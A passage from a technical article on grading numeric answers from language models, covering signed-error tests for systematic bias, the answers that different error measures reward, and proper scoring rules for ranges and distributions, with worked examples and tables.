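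Five of the 19 answers stated that this setup needs no correction, which is true of machines calibrated differently. The other 14 didn't mention a correction. When Nusrat reran the questions at high reasoning effort, the model still left out the correction in 14 of 20 answers.

The 1% band caught all 19 errors, but a 5% band would have missed at least two. The error is below 5% whenever *d* is below about 2.5 cm. At the beam energy in Nusrat's published example, *d* is 1.5 cm and the error is 3.0%, so the answer would pass with a 5% band. Nusrat doesn't give the energies for the 19 errors, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 38 wrong answers on the whole benchmark, and 21 of them were within 5% of the key. Only 17 were further off, so at least two of the 19 would have passed. A 5% band would have raised the model's overall score from 93.7% to 97.2%.

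The overall score hides the pattern even with the narrower band. GPT-6 Luna scored 93.5%, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5, but half of Claude Sonnet 5.5's wrong answers came from a single mistake. Signed errors would reveal it, because all 19 of these errors are positive. If errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, 19 would fall in the same direction by chance about once in 260,000 tries.

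Asking the questions again can also help separate repeated mistakes from random ones. Nusrat ran five cheaper models a second time. GPT-6 Luna failed 20 questions in both runs, and on 12 of them its two wrong answers agreed within the band. The larger of two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, failed 58 questions in both runs but gave matching wrong answers on only seven. Averaging a model's answers across runs would reduce random mistakes much more than repeated ones.

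A narrow band can also fail an answer because of a discrepancy between the question and its source. Nusrat later found that some shielding questions stated a rule that differs from the one in the official report they were based on. Gemini 4 Argon followed the report on two of these questions and was marked wrong on both, for answers 1.1% and 2.2% above the key. A 5% band would have accepted both. An evaluator who keeps the signed errors can grade with a wider band and still check for bias.

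### Errors that cancel within one answer

The signed-error test uses only final answers, so it misses mistakes that cancel out earlier in the calculation. GPT-6 Luna made two such mistakes on the hardest beam-calibration questions. In all 20, it used the continuous-beam formula for a pulsed beam, which makes the dose slightly too low. In 14, it also underestimated a measure of how deeply the beam penetrates, which makes the dose too high. Four of its seven passing answers contained both mistakes.

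Nusrat recreated these mistakes on ten public questions. The first mistake alone lowered the answers by 0.20% to 0.73%, enough to make five of the ten fail. The second alone raised them by 0.68% to 1.47% and made all ten fail. With both mistakes, seven answers passed when the second mistake was smallest, and two passed when it was largest.

Finding these mistakes requires reading the working. Even when an answer is marked wrong, the size of its error can suggest the wrong cause. Ten of GPT-6 Luna's answers were off by about as much as a wrong reference temperature would cause, but only three of them used that temperature.

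Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, found more faulty working behind accepted answers. They regraded MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical calculations in which answers within 5% normally count as correct, using a language model to check the formula, the patient's values and the arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop could come from stricter rounding rules, since an answer of 10.65 now had to be correct to within 0.005. They also removed 108 faulty questions. The drop may therefore overstate how much faulty reasoning the 5% band had hidden, and it doesn't show whether the errors were in the same direction.

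A language model that checks the work can share the bias it is supposed to find. Nusrat built 20 more cases with the inverse-square correction left out and asked six models to check a colleague's result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of 20 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but still accepted six wrong results. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rejected every wrong result. Nusrat chose this mistake after seeing the earlier results, so the numbers don't show how common such failures are.

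### Systematic errors in recalled facts

All of these questions supplied the inputs, so they can't show whether models are biased when they recall a number. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested this at the US Federal Reserve with one 2024 model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which had no web access. They asked for quarterly US economic statistics, repeated each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table shows the average signed errors in percentage points, positive where the model was too high.

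| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment rate | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | +0.53 | +0.66 | +0.08 | −3.95 |
| 1960s | +0.45 | +0.28 | 0.00 | −3.47 |
| 1970s | −0.01 | +0.98 | +0.12 | −2.02 |
| 1980s | +0.32 | +0.59 | +0.03 | −0.75 |
| 1990s | +0.38 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −2.33 |
| 2000s | +0.37 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| 2010s | +0.24 | +0.06 | −0.03 | +0.82 |

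The model recalled unemployment with almost no bias, but its inflation figures for the 1970s were on average nearly a percentage point too high, and asking ten times did not average out the error. This bias accounts for about two thirds of the model's squared error on inflation for the decade.

Industrial production shows why grouping errors by decade matters. Over the last three decades in the table, the average error is only about −0.3 points, because later positive errors partly cancel the errors of −2.3 points in the 1990s.

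The bias in GDP growth is smaller and takes more data to establish. From 1980 to 2019, the model's figures were about 0.33 points too high on average. If we treat the 160 quarters as independent, this is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, but the 1990s are the only decade in which the bias on its own is more than two standard errors from zero.

A separate regression by Crane and colleagues gives similar evidence. They asked the model for the first published growth figures and told it not to use later data. From 1990 to 2024, leaving out 2020, its answers were about 0.37 points too high, almost four standard errors from zero. This estimate is the regression's constant term, which is close to a test of the average error, although the regression was meant to test whether knowledge of later quarters affected the answers.

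Whether a band would hide these errors depends on how the evaluator defines it. If growth was 2.5%, a band of 5% of the true value allows an error of only 0.125 percentage points, so an answer with a typical error would fail. A band of half a percentage point could pass many of the same answers. Crane and colleagues didn't grade the answers as right or wrong, so their results show the bias but don't show that a benchmark missed it.

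One study found a possible source of systematic error. When models were asked for revised GDP growth, their answers behaved like a weighted average of the revised figures (about 59%) and the first published ones (41%). If a statistics agency usually revises a series upwards, a model that mixes the figures this way will tend to give answers that are too low. This could affect many recalled statistics, but the study doesn't show how many.

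Rounding is another possible source of small systematic errors. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models gave investment advice without web search, and 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of five. With web search, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models but only to 96% for GPT-4o. Recommendations have no true value, so this shows a preference for round numbers, not a measured error. When models round facts, the errors cancel if they round up as often as down, but they don't cancel when many people ask about the same fact. A model that always gives Japan's population in October 2025 as 125 million is 1.6% too high, but grading that accepts answers within 5% marks it right.

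Some studies have found that models tend to give low numbers. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open models on calculations designed so that every digit should appear equally often in the correct answers, and the models gave small digits too often. A wrong final digit hardly changes a large number, so this preference doesn't by itself show how far off the answers were. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), models consistently undercounted objects in images when there were more than 50, and stronger models started undercounting at higher numbers. These are errors of perception rather than memory, and some of the undercounting may be the pull towards middling guesses that appears whenever results are grouped by true value. Hobor and colleagues found that models also gave low estimates of prevalence, the share of people who have a condition.

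Evaluators could test recalled facts directly for systematic error with little extra work, using answers they already have. When models answered OfficeQA Pro from memory, their answers fell within 5% of the answer key about as often as they would if their errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%. With that spread, one answer to each of the 133 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 5%. Detecting a bias of 1% with the same probability would take answers to more than 3,000 questions.

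## Scoring a single number

Signed errors show whether a model's answers lean high or low. To compare models' accuracy, an evaluator also has to score the size of each error. An exact answer scores zero under every common measure, but when a model is unsure, the answer with the best expected score depends on the measure. A well-informed model can therefore score worse than a poorly informed one because it gave an answer suited to a different measure.

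Suppose a company has 100 employees. One model answers 50 and another answers 200.

| Measure | Answer of 50 | Answer of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 50 | 100 |
| Squared error | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Percentage error (error divided by the true value) | 50% | 100% |
| Relative error (error divided by the answer) | 100% | 50% |
| Size of the log error | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The answer of 50 has the smaller absolute error because it is numerically closer to the true value. Its advantage is larger under squared error, since an error twice as large counts four times as much. Percentage error and relative error rank the two answers in opposite orders. Only the log error scores them the same. It also has no units, so a question about a company and one about a country can count equally. An evaluator can score ranges the same way, by computing the interval score on the logarithms of the bounds.

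### The best answer under each measure

Now suppose the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for the number of people the company employs. These probabilities form a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread of 1. The median is 100, so the model gives equal chances to the number being above or below 100. It gives about a two-thirds chance that the number is between 37 and 272. The distribution's long upper tail raises its mean to 165.

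The table shows the average score for each of four possible answers if the model's belief is accurate. Lower is better in every column.

| Answer | Absolute error | Root mean squared error | Size of log error | Percentage error | Squared percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 126 | 216 | 0.9 | 197% | 15.7 |
| 100 | 113 | 226 | 0.8 | 113% | 5.1 |
| 37 | 132 | 251 | 1.2 | 68% | 0.79 |
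| 22 | 144 | 259 | 1.6 | 73% | 0.63 |

The best answer is 165 under squared error and 100 under absolute or log error. Under percentage error it is 37, or 22 if the evaluator squares the percentage error before averaging. Under relative error it is higher, at 272. All of these answers come from the same belief, so the differences between them are not evidence about what the model knows.

Percentage error even ranks a useless answer above an honest one. A model that always answered zero would have a percentage error of 100%, which is lower than the expected error of 113% from giving its median.

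### Why percentage error rewards low guesses

Guessing low limits the possible error, because a non-negative answer that is too low can be at most 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any amount.

The exact figure of 37 comes from the way percentage error weights the possible true values. If the model answers *x*, its expected percentage error is

∫ |*x* − *y*| × (1/*y*) × *f*(*y*) d*y*

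where *f*(*y*) is the probability density the model gives to the true value *y*. Without the factor 1/*y*, this would be the expected absolute error. The best answer under absolute error is the median, which has half the probability on each side. The best answer under percentage error is therefore also a median, but of a belief in which small values count for more and large values for less.

Let *z* be the natural logarithm of *y*. The belief is then a bell curve centered on ln 100, and the factor 1/*y* is exp(−*z*). Multiplying the two gives

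exp(−(*z* − ln 100)²/2) × exp(−*z*) = constant × exp(−(*z* − ln 100 + 1)²/2)

This is the same bell curve moved down by 1, so its median is 100/e, or about 37. Squaring the percentage error changes the factor to 1/*y*², which moves the curve down by 2 and puts its median at 13.5. The best answer under squared error is the mean, which for this curve is 13.5 × e^0.5, or about 22.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved a general result that if an evaluator multiplies a score by a weight that depends on the true value, the best answer becomes the same summary (such as the median or mean) of a reweighted belief.

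Percentage error favors low answers less strongly when the model is more certain. If the spread on the logarithmic scale is *s*, the best answer under percentage error is the median times exp(−*s*²). That is 63% below the median for a spread of 1, about 4% below for 0.2 and 1% below for 0.1. The choice of score hardly matters for facts a model nearly knows. But training a model to minimize percentage error could create a bias of about 4%, which is larger than the 3% bias that the signed-error test was meant to detect in the earlier examples.

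Percentage error is nevertheless popular. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) says it was also common in influenza forecasting, but calls the summary that percentage error rewards "rather exotic".

### Matching the question to the score

Gneiting's simulation shows how badly a mismatch can distort a comparison. In it, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The first knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean. The second always answers 5 and the third always answers 0.05, both ignoring the data.

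The informed forecaster won on squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the constant low guess. But the low guess won narrowly on absolute error and had a percentage error about 18 times smaller. The constant high guess won on relative error. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* describes a similar result, in which a naive method beat a statistical model on both absolute and percentage error when the model reported means.

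Gneiting then added a forecaster who had the same knowledge as the informed one but chose the best answer for each measure. This forecaster tied for first on squared error and won on the other three. The informed forecaster had lost because nobody had said which summary of its belief to report.

An evaluator can fix this by telling the forecaster in advance which score will be used, or by asking for a particular summary and using a score that is consistent for it. A score is consistent for a summary if reporting that summary gives the best expected score. Consistency for point answers is analogous to propriety for stated distributions.

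| What the question asks for | Answer in the example | Consistent score |
|---|---|---|
| The value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below (median) | 100 | absolute error or size of the log error |
| The average over all possible values (mean) | 165 | squared error |
| A value that the truth has a 10% chance of exceeding (90th percentile) | 360 | absolute error, with answers that are too low counting nine times as much |

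The question "What is your best guess?" leaves open which summary of its distribution a model should report. A model could answer with the most likely value, which in this example is 37, where the density peaks. That is a good answer to one reading of the question, but it would score poorly on absolute error. Changing the score wouldn't help, because for continuous quantities no score always makes the most likely value the best report (Thorarinsdottir, 2021, *Forecast evaluation II*).

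This ambiguity matters for language models because ordinary text generation implicitly minimizes right-or-wrong error, as *TRACT* (2025) explains, so it suits exact matching better than it suits error scores. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik et al., 2024) proposes drawing several answers from the model and then computing the summary that fits the score, such as their median for absolute error. Evaluators who do this should state that they are testing the model together with the sampling procedure.

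For most factual questions, the median is a sensible default. It has a plain meaning, and it is the best answer under both absolute error and log error. The mean is better when someone will add the answers up. Suppose a model's belief about the number of employees at each of 1,000 companies has a median of 100 and a mean of 165, and the belief is accurate. The medians add up to 100,000 employees, but the expected total is 165,000.

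The choice of summary also affects the test for systematic error. A model that correctly reports means will have log errors that average above zero whenever its probability distribution has a long upper tail. With a spread of 0.2, the mean is 2% above the median, so an evaluator who expected medians would find a 2% bias even though the model made no mistake. Testing log errors for bias therefore makes most sense when the model was asked for a median.

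### Country statistics and a bounded error score

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) scored factual recall by the size of the error. They asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including population, unemployment and access to electricity, for about 200 countries each, which made 2,225 questions per model. To score each answer, they divided the difference between it and the World Bank's figure by the larger of the two.

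This measure is the log error in another form. Dividing the difference by the larger value gives one minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger, so

WorldBench error = 1 − exp(−|log error|)

On this measure, an answer of half the true value and an answer of double the true value both score 0.5. The best answer for the company in the example is 100. Unlike the log error, the score can't exceed 1. An answer ten times the true value scores 0.9 and one a thousand times the true value scores 0.999, so very large errors can't dominate an average, but the average hardly distinguishes between them.

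The cap can also change which answer is best. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a value of 100, 30% to 1,000 and 30% to 10,000. The best answer under log error is the median, 1,000. Under the WorldBench measure, answering 100 gives an expected error of 0.57 and answering 1,000 gives 0.63. The error grows little once an answer is already far off, so the model does better here by giving the most likely value.

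The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times as high. Each of the 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. Adding web search to one model from the company Cohere cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231.

The size of the gap between regions depends on how the evaluator summarizes the errors. In a version of the analysis without GPT-4, the median errors were 0.19 for North America and 0.462 for Sub-Saharan Africa, a ratio of 2.4. Converted to log errors, these are 0.21 and 0.62, a ratio of almost three. Typical answers were therefore off by a factor of 1.2 in North America and 1.9 in Sub-Saharan Africa. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the larger gap in the medians to outliers such as Bermuda, one of only three places the World Bank includes in North America.

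Some of the error comes from the answer key. The questions didn't name a year, and the key was an average over three years. Using a single year instead would have changed the key by 5.6% on average and by 9.1% for unemployment. The evaluation also left out the 11% of replies, including refusals, from which the program couldn't extract a number. Leaving them out could make the regional gap look too small. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) asked a model for figures on 213 countries and found that most of the countries with the highest refusal rates were in Sub-Saharan Africa.

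These models are long out of date, but the regional gap has persisted in newer ones. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about official statistics for three countries. When asked in English, the models averaged 49% to 50% correct for the United Kingdom and the United States and 20% for Nigeria. On a larger set drawn from the World Bank and household surveys, Claude Opus 5 was right on 26% of 5,358 statistics about African countries. The grader marked answers only as right or wrong, so the results don't show how large the errors were.

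Two recent studies did measure the size of errors, although only in predictions of survey responses. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger absolute errors for countries with lower incomes and less internet access. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found a similar pattern for life satisfaction.

### Dividing the error by the tolerance

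A benchmark that already has tolerance bands can turn them into an error score by dividing each absolute error by the largest error the band allows. *ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that explore simulated buildings. A score of 1 is the edge of the band, 0.5 is half the allowed error, and 3 is three times the allowed error. This puts errors in distances (meters), floor areas (square meters) and gaps (centimeters) on one scale.

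The agents had to estimate the widths of 20 gaps between pieces of furniture to within 10 cm. Three models had identical pass rates but very different errors.

| Model | Gap widths within 10 cm | Median error ÷ tolerance | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10% | 2.2 | 22 cm |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2.4 | 24 cm |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 4.7 | 47 cm |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 0.45 | 4.5 cm |

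The same thing happened among models that usually passed. On questions about distances between objects, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 70% of the time, but their median errors were 0.5 and 0.875 times the tolerance. When Ran and colleagues halved the tolerance, their pass rates fell to 50% and 30%. With only 20 questions of each type, differences this small could be due to chance.

The score's meaning depends on the tolerance, so it helps to compare the tolerance with the errors people make. Ran and colleagues asked two people to make the same three kinds of estimate from images. Of their 120 estimates, 92% were within the tolerance and 53% were within half of it. A score of 1 therefore corresponds to roughly the largest error a careful person would normally make.

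The answers that score best also depend on how the tolerance varies with the true value. For gap widths, the tolerance is always 10 cm, so the score is absolute error in different units and favors the median. For distances, the tolerance is 2 meters or 20% of the true distance, whichever is larger. Above 10 meters, the score is therefore five times the percentage error, which again favors low guesses. An evaluator can avoid this by setting the tolerance for each question without using the true value, for example by basing it on the typical size of similar objects.

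### Zeros, negative numbers and percentages

Percentage error and log error are both undefined when the true value is zero, which can be the case for a large share of questions. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models predict how many students completed particular college programs, and the correct number was zero in 209 of 608 cases. It added one to both the model's answer and the true value before taking the log error.

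Adding one works reasonably well for counts, but the choice of constant affects the scores. If the true count is zero, an answer of 3 has a log error of 1.39, the same as for an answer of about 4,000 when the truth is 1,000. Adding ten instead would reduce the first error to 0.26 and barely change the second. With measurements, the effect also depends on the unit, because adding one to a population in millions adds a million people. An evaluator should check whether the ranking changes with a different constant. If it does, it is better to score small counts by absolute error and report them separately.

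Economic growth, trade balances and temperatures in Celsius can be negative or close to zero, so dividing the error by the true value makes little sense. If growth was 0.1% and a model answers 0.6%, its percentage error is 500%, although it is only half a percentage point off. Absolute error works for these quantities. To compare growth with temperature, the evaluator can divide each error by a scale fixed in advance, such as the usual change from one year to the next. Unlike dividing by the true value, this doesn't change which answer is best, but a common scale isn't enough to pool scores fairly across questions.

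Answers that are percentages need care near 0 and 100. Suppose 99% of a country's people have electricity and a model answers 96%. The answer is only 3% too low, but it implies that four times as many people lack electricity as actually do. If that number matters, the evaluator can compare log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the share with electricity to the share without. The error is then 1.42, about twelve times the error for answering 47% when the truth is 50%. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, which are common values for access to electricity, so the plain difference in percentage points is the safer general choice.

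### Wrong units and extreme errors

An evaluator should determine the units before computing any errors. If a reply includes a unit, the scoring program should convert the number to the answer key's unit, as Ran and colleagues did. If it doesn't, the fairest rule is to assume the unit requested in the question. Choosing whichever unit brings the reply closest to the correct answer would hide mistakes.

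Unit mistakes are easy to spot in log errors because each kind of mistake shifts the error by the same amount, whatever the quantity. Answering in thousands instead of units shifts the log error by −6.91, and answering in miles instead of kilometers shifts it by −0.48. If many errors fall close to one of these values, the evaluator should read those replies.

The scoring program can make such mistakes too. Moayeri and colleagues checked 945 random replies by hand and found that their program had read 98.7% of the numbers correctly. Among 825 replies with errors above 0.85, it had read only 93.7% correctly. Large errors are therefore the most worth checking by hand, because misread numbers are more common among them.

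Some extreme errors will be genuine, and then the choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose 97 of a model's 100 answers are 2% too high and the other three are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

| Summary of the 100 errors | Three answers 1,000 times too high | Three answers 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | about 3,000% | 4.9% |
| Median percentage error | 2% | 2% |
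| Mean size of the log error | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Mean WorldBench error | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The mean percentage error is dominated by three answers in one case and barely reflects how wrong they are in the other. The median describes the typical answer well, but it would still be 2% if 49 answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it would be a poor way to judge a model that states drug doses. The mean log error counts the extreme answers without being dominated by them, although its value of 0.23 corresponds to an error of about 25%, which none of the 100 answers has.

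For positive quantities, evaluators can rank models by mean absolute log error, since Gneiting's results are about average scores. They should also publish the median error and the share of answers that are wrong by more than a factor of ten. For the model above, the median error would be 2% and the share would be 3%, which together describe the model better than any single average.

When a model answers the same question several times, taking the median of its answers can remove many extreme errors before scoring. *OmniPred* (2024) trained a language model to predict numeric results and found that it sometimes got the exponent wrong, which produced outliers. On a large set of machine-learning experiments, the average error was 0.15 using the median of the sampled answers and 0.23 using their mean. On an easier set, where the model made almost no large mistakes, the average error was 0.01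 with either method.

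## Scoring a range or a full distribution

Scoring a range means judging its width as well as its position. The standard scores combine the two in one number. They are also proper, which means a model gets its best expected score when its stated range or distribution matches its own probabilities.

### Why coverage is not enough

A model can reach the right coverage with uninformative ranges. If it answers nine out of ten questions about prices with "zero to a trillion dollars" and the tenth with a narrow range that is far too low, its 90% ranges will have 90% coverage.

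Reporting the average width as well would expose this model, but Gneiting and Raftery showed by simulation that even the two figures together can mislead. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which two doctors give patients 60% ranges for their recovery time. In past records, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob picks three quarters of his patients at random and tells them "zero to five years", and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Both doctors have 60% coverage, but the average width is 3.75 years for Bob's ranges and 4 for Alice's. Bob's ranges therefore look better, although a quarter of his patients get a useless answer.

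Min and colleagues did the same to ranges from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set their width. On simulated data, they shrank 4% of the 90% ranges to a single point and widened the rest to compensate. The average width fell from 22.9 to 22.6, and coverage stayed at about 91%. They suggest checking whether a method gives the same range when rerun on the same case. Evaluators can do this with a language model by asking each question several times.

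### The interval score

For a range from *l* to *u* with a confidence level of 1 − *α*, the formula is

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the range to the true value)

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, *α* is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score.

Suppose a train ticket costs $117.60 and three models each give a 90% range for the price.

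| 90% range | Width | Distance outside | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to $130 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| $110 to $115 | 5 | 2.6 | 52 | 57 |
| $0 to $1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second range is off by only $2.60, but at 90% confidence each dollar outside the range adds 20 to the score. At 50% confidence, each dollar would add only 4, and the score would be 15.4. Scores at different confidence levels therefore aren't comparable, and an evaluator should ask every model for ranges at the same level.

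### Proof that the interval score is proper

Let *f*(*y*) be the probability density that the model gives to each possible true value *y*. Its expected score for a range from *l* to *u* is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) ∫ (*l* − *y*) *f*(*y*) d*y* + (2/*α*) ∫ (*y* − *u*) *f*(*y*) d*y*

where the first integral covers all values below *l* and the second covers all values above *u*. The derivative with respect to the upper bound is

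1 − (2/*α*) × P(*y* > *u*)

The derivative of the expected score with respect to the upper bound is zero when P(*y* > *u*) = *α*/2. The derivative with respect to the lower bound is (2/*α*) × P(*y* < *l*) − 1, which is zero when P(*y* < *l*) = *α*/2. The second derivatives are (2/*α*) times the density at each bound, so they are never negative and the solution is a minimum. The best 90% range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side under the model's probabilities.

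The ticket example shows why this works. Raising the upper bound by $1 always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 20 if the price is above the range. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score as long as the model assigns more than a 1 in 20 chance to a higher price.

If the model's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, the 90% range that matches it is about $33 wide and has an expected score of 41. A range half as wide would contain the price only 59% of the time and have an expected score of 63. A range twice as wide would almost always contain the price, but its expected score would be 66.

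The interval score also ranks the two doctors correctly. For a 60% range, the penalty is 5 for each year by which the recovery time falls outside the range. Lowering the upper bound from four years to zero reduces the width by 4. But at every point in between, at least 40% of patients have still not recovered, so each year removed adds at least 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the expected penalty, or at least 8 in total. Bob's "immediately" is therefore at least 8 − 4 = 4 points worse than Alice's range. By similar reasoning, his "zero to five years" is at most 1 point better. On average he scores at least 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points worse than Alice, whatever the distribution of recovery times.

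### Ranges on a log scale

As with point answers, taking the logarithm of the true value and both bounds before scoring keeps questions about large quantities from dominating the average. The width becomes ln(*u*/*l*), and the distance becomes ln(*l*/*y*) if the true value is below the range or ln(*y*/*u*) if it is above.

On this scale, the range from $100 to $130 scores ln(130/100) = 0.26. The range from $110 to $115 scores ln(115/110) + 20 × ln(117.6/115) = 0.49.

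The log version is still proper because logarithms keep values in the same order. If a model assigns a 5% chance to the price being above $136, it also assigns a 5% chance to the logarithm of the price being above ln 136, so the honest bounds correspond to the same prices on both scales. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that any strictly increasing transformation keeps scores of this kind proper.

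Switching to a log scale can still change which of two imperfect ranges scores better. Suppose the true value is 100, one model gives a 90% range of 50 to 90, and another gives 110 to 190. Lower interval scores are better, so the first range does better on the plain scale (240 against 280), but the second does better on the log scale (2.45 against 2.70). Bosse and colleagues found that model rankings changed when they rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a log scale.

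The log version requires both bounds to be positive. The range from $0 to $1,000 has an infinite width on the log scale, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the lower bound approaches zero. Replacing the zero with $1 gives a score of 6.9, and replacing it with one cent gives 11.5, though the three ranges are about equally useless. Evaluators should tell models that the lower bound must be above zero.

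*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using the plain version for answers of similar size, such as the years of 20th-century events, and the log version for quantities that are always positive and span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States or of babies born each day. QuantSightBench, a benchmark of language models' numeric forecasts, uses the log version.

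Greenberg was designing an app that trains people to state calibrated ranges, and neither version worked well. For example, people who admitted ignorance by giving a very wide range lost a lot of points. For quantities that span orders of magnitude, the app uses a rule that gives up to 10 points and takes away at most about 57. A range earns the most points if it is narrow and the true value is near its middle on a log scale. Before scoring, the app lowers the lower bound by 40% and raises the upper bound by 40%, so people still get some points when the true value is right at the edge of their range.

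This rule isn't proper, as Greenberg acknowledges. In the ticket example, the range that contains the price gets 7.7 points and the one that misses it gets 7.6. A forecaster whose belief has a spread of 10% can expect about 7.6 points for an honest 90% range, but about 8.0 for a single number 9% above the median. This flaw may be acceptable in an app that people enjoy using. A benchmark that ranked models by this rule would favor overconfident ones, so benchmarks should use the log interval score instead.

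### From one quantile to a full distribution

The interval score judges two bounds together, whereas the pinball loss judges one. Suppose a model states *q* as the value that the truth has a probability *τ* of falling below. Its pinball loss is

*τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the true value *y* is above *q*

(1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

For the median, *τ* is 0.5 and the loss is half the absolute error. For the 95th percentile, an answer that is too low has 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount.

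The bounds of a 90% range are the 5th and 95th percentiles. For the range from $110 to $115, the pinball losses are 0.05 × 7.6 = 0.38 and 0.95 × 2.6 = 2.47. Their sum is 2.85, and multiplying it by 20 gives the interval score, 57. In general, the interval score is 2/*α* times the sum of the two pinball losses.

A model can describe more of its belief by giving a median and several ranges. The weighted interval score combines these. For a median *m* and *K* ranges, it is

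[½ × |*y* − *m*| + sum over the ranges of (*α*/2) × interval score] / (*K* + ½)

The weight *α*/2 cancels the 2/*α* in the penalty, so each dollar by which the true value falls outside a range adds the same amount to the score, whichever range it is. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) shows that the result is the average of twice the pinball loss over all the stated quantiles. The weight has to multiply both the width and the penalty. If a program applied it only to the width, a model would get its best score by giving its 99.5% range and labeling it a 90% range.

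*EpiFlow* (2026), which introduces a system for forecasting disease from wastewater data, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

As a model states more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages twice the pinball loss over every possible quantile. The usual formula for CRPS looks different but gives the same result:

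CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the stated probability that the true value *y* is at most *x*, and **1**{*x* ≥ *y*} is one if *y* is at most *x* and zero otherwise. Each *x* is one of Matheson and Winkler's cuts in the number line.

The proof that CRPS is proper looks at one cut at a time. Suppose the model believes that the true value is below the cut with probability *p*, but states *q*. The expected squared difference is

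*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *q* = *p*. The same holds at every cut, so no other distribution has a better expected score than the one the model believes.

For a point answer, CRPS equals the absolute error, so an evaluator can compare a model that gives only points with one that gives distributions, in the same units.

CRPS also works on a set of sampled answers. It is the average distance between the answers and the true value, minus half the average distance between two answers drawn at random with replacement. Suppose a model's five answers for the ticket price are $110, $115, $118, $120 and $130. They are $5.08 from the true price on average. The average distance between two draws is $7.20, so the CRPS is $5.08 − $3.60 = $1.48.

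### The log score

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value:

log score = −ln *f*(*y*)

The logarithmic score is proper. Suppose the model's belief is the density *g* but it states *f*. Stating *f* instead of *g* worsens its expected score by the average of −ln(*f*/*g*) under *g*. Since −ln *t* is never less than 1 − *t*, this average is at least 1 − ∫ *f*(*y*) d*y*. The integral of a probability density can't exceed one, so the average is never negative and stating *f* can't improve the expected score.

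Statisticians fit most of their models by minimizing the log score, a method usually called maximum likelihood (Waghmare and Ziegel). The log score can heavily penalize poorly stated uncertainty that barely affects a point score. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, fitted models to simulated data that were more scattered in some places than in others. On 2,000 new values, a model that assumed the same scatter everywhere had a mean squared error of 7.39, compared with 6.99 for a model that let the scatter vary. The first model's average log score was about 3.3, compared with 1.7 for the second.

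Evaluators who use the log score don't have to choose between a plain scale and a log scale, because, as Bosse and colleagues note, changing the scale leaves the differences between forecasts' scores the same.

But when the true values are whole numbers, a forecaster can get an excellent log score without knowing which number is right, by putting a very tall, narrow spike of density on each whole number. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting challenge. To avoid it, an evaluator can score the probability of each whole number instead of a density, or use CRPS.

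### When proper scores disagree

Suppose two models forecast the ticket price with bell curves centered on $120. One has a spread of $10 and the other a spread of $1. The table shows their scores for the actual price of $117.60 and for two other possible prices.

| True price | CRPS, spread of $10 | CRPS, spread of $1 | Log score, spread of $10 | Log score, spread of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
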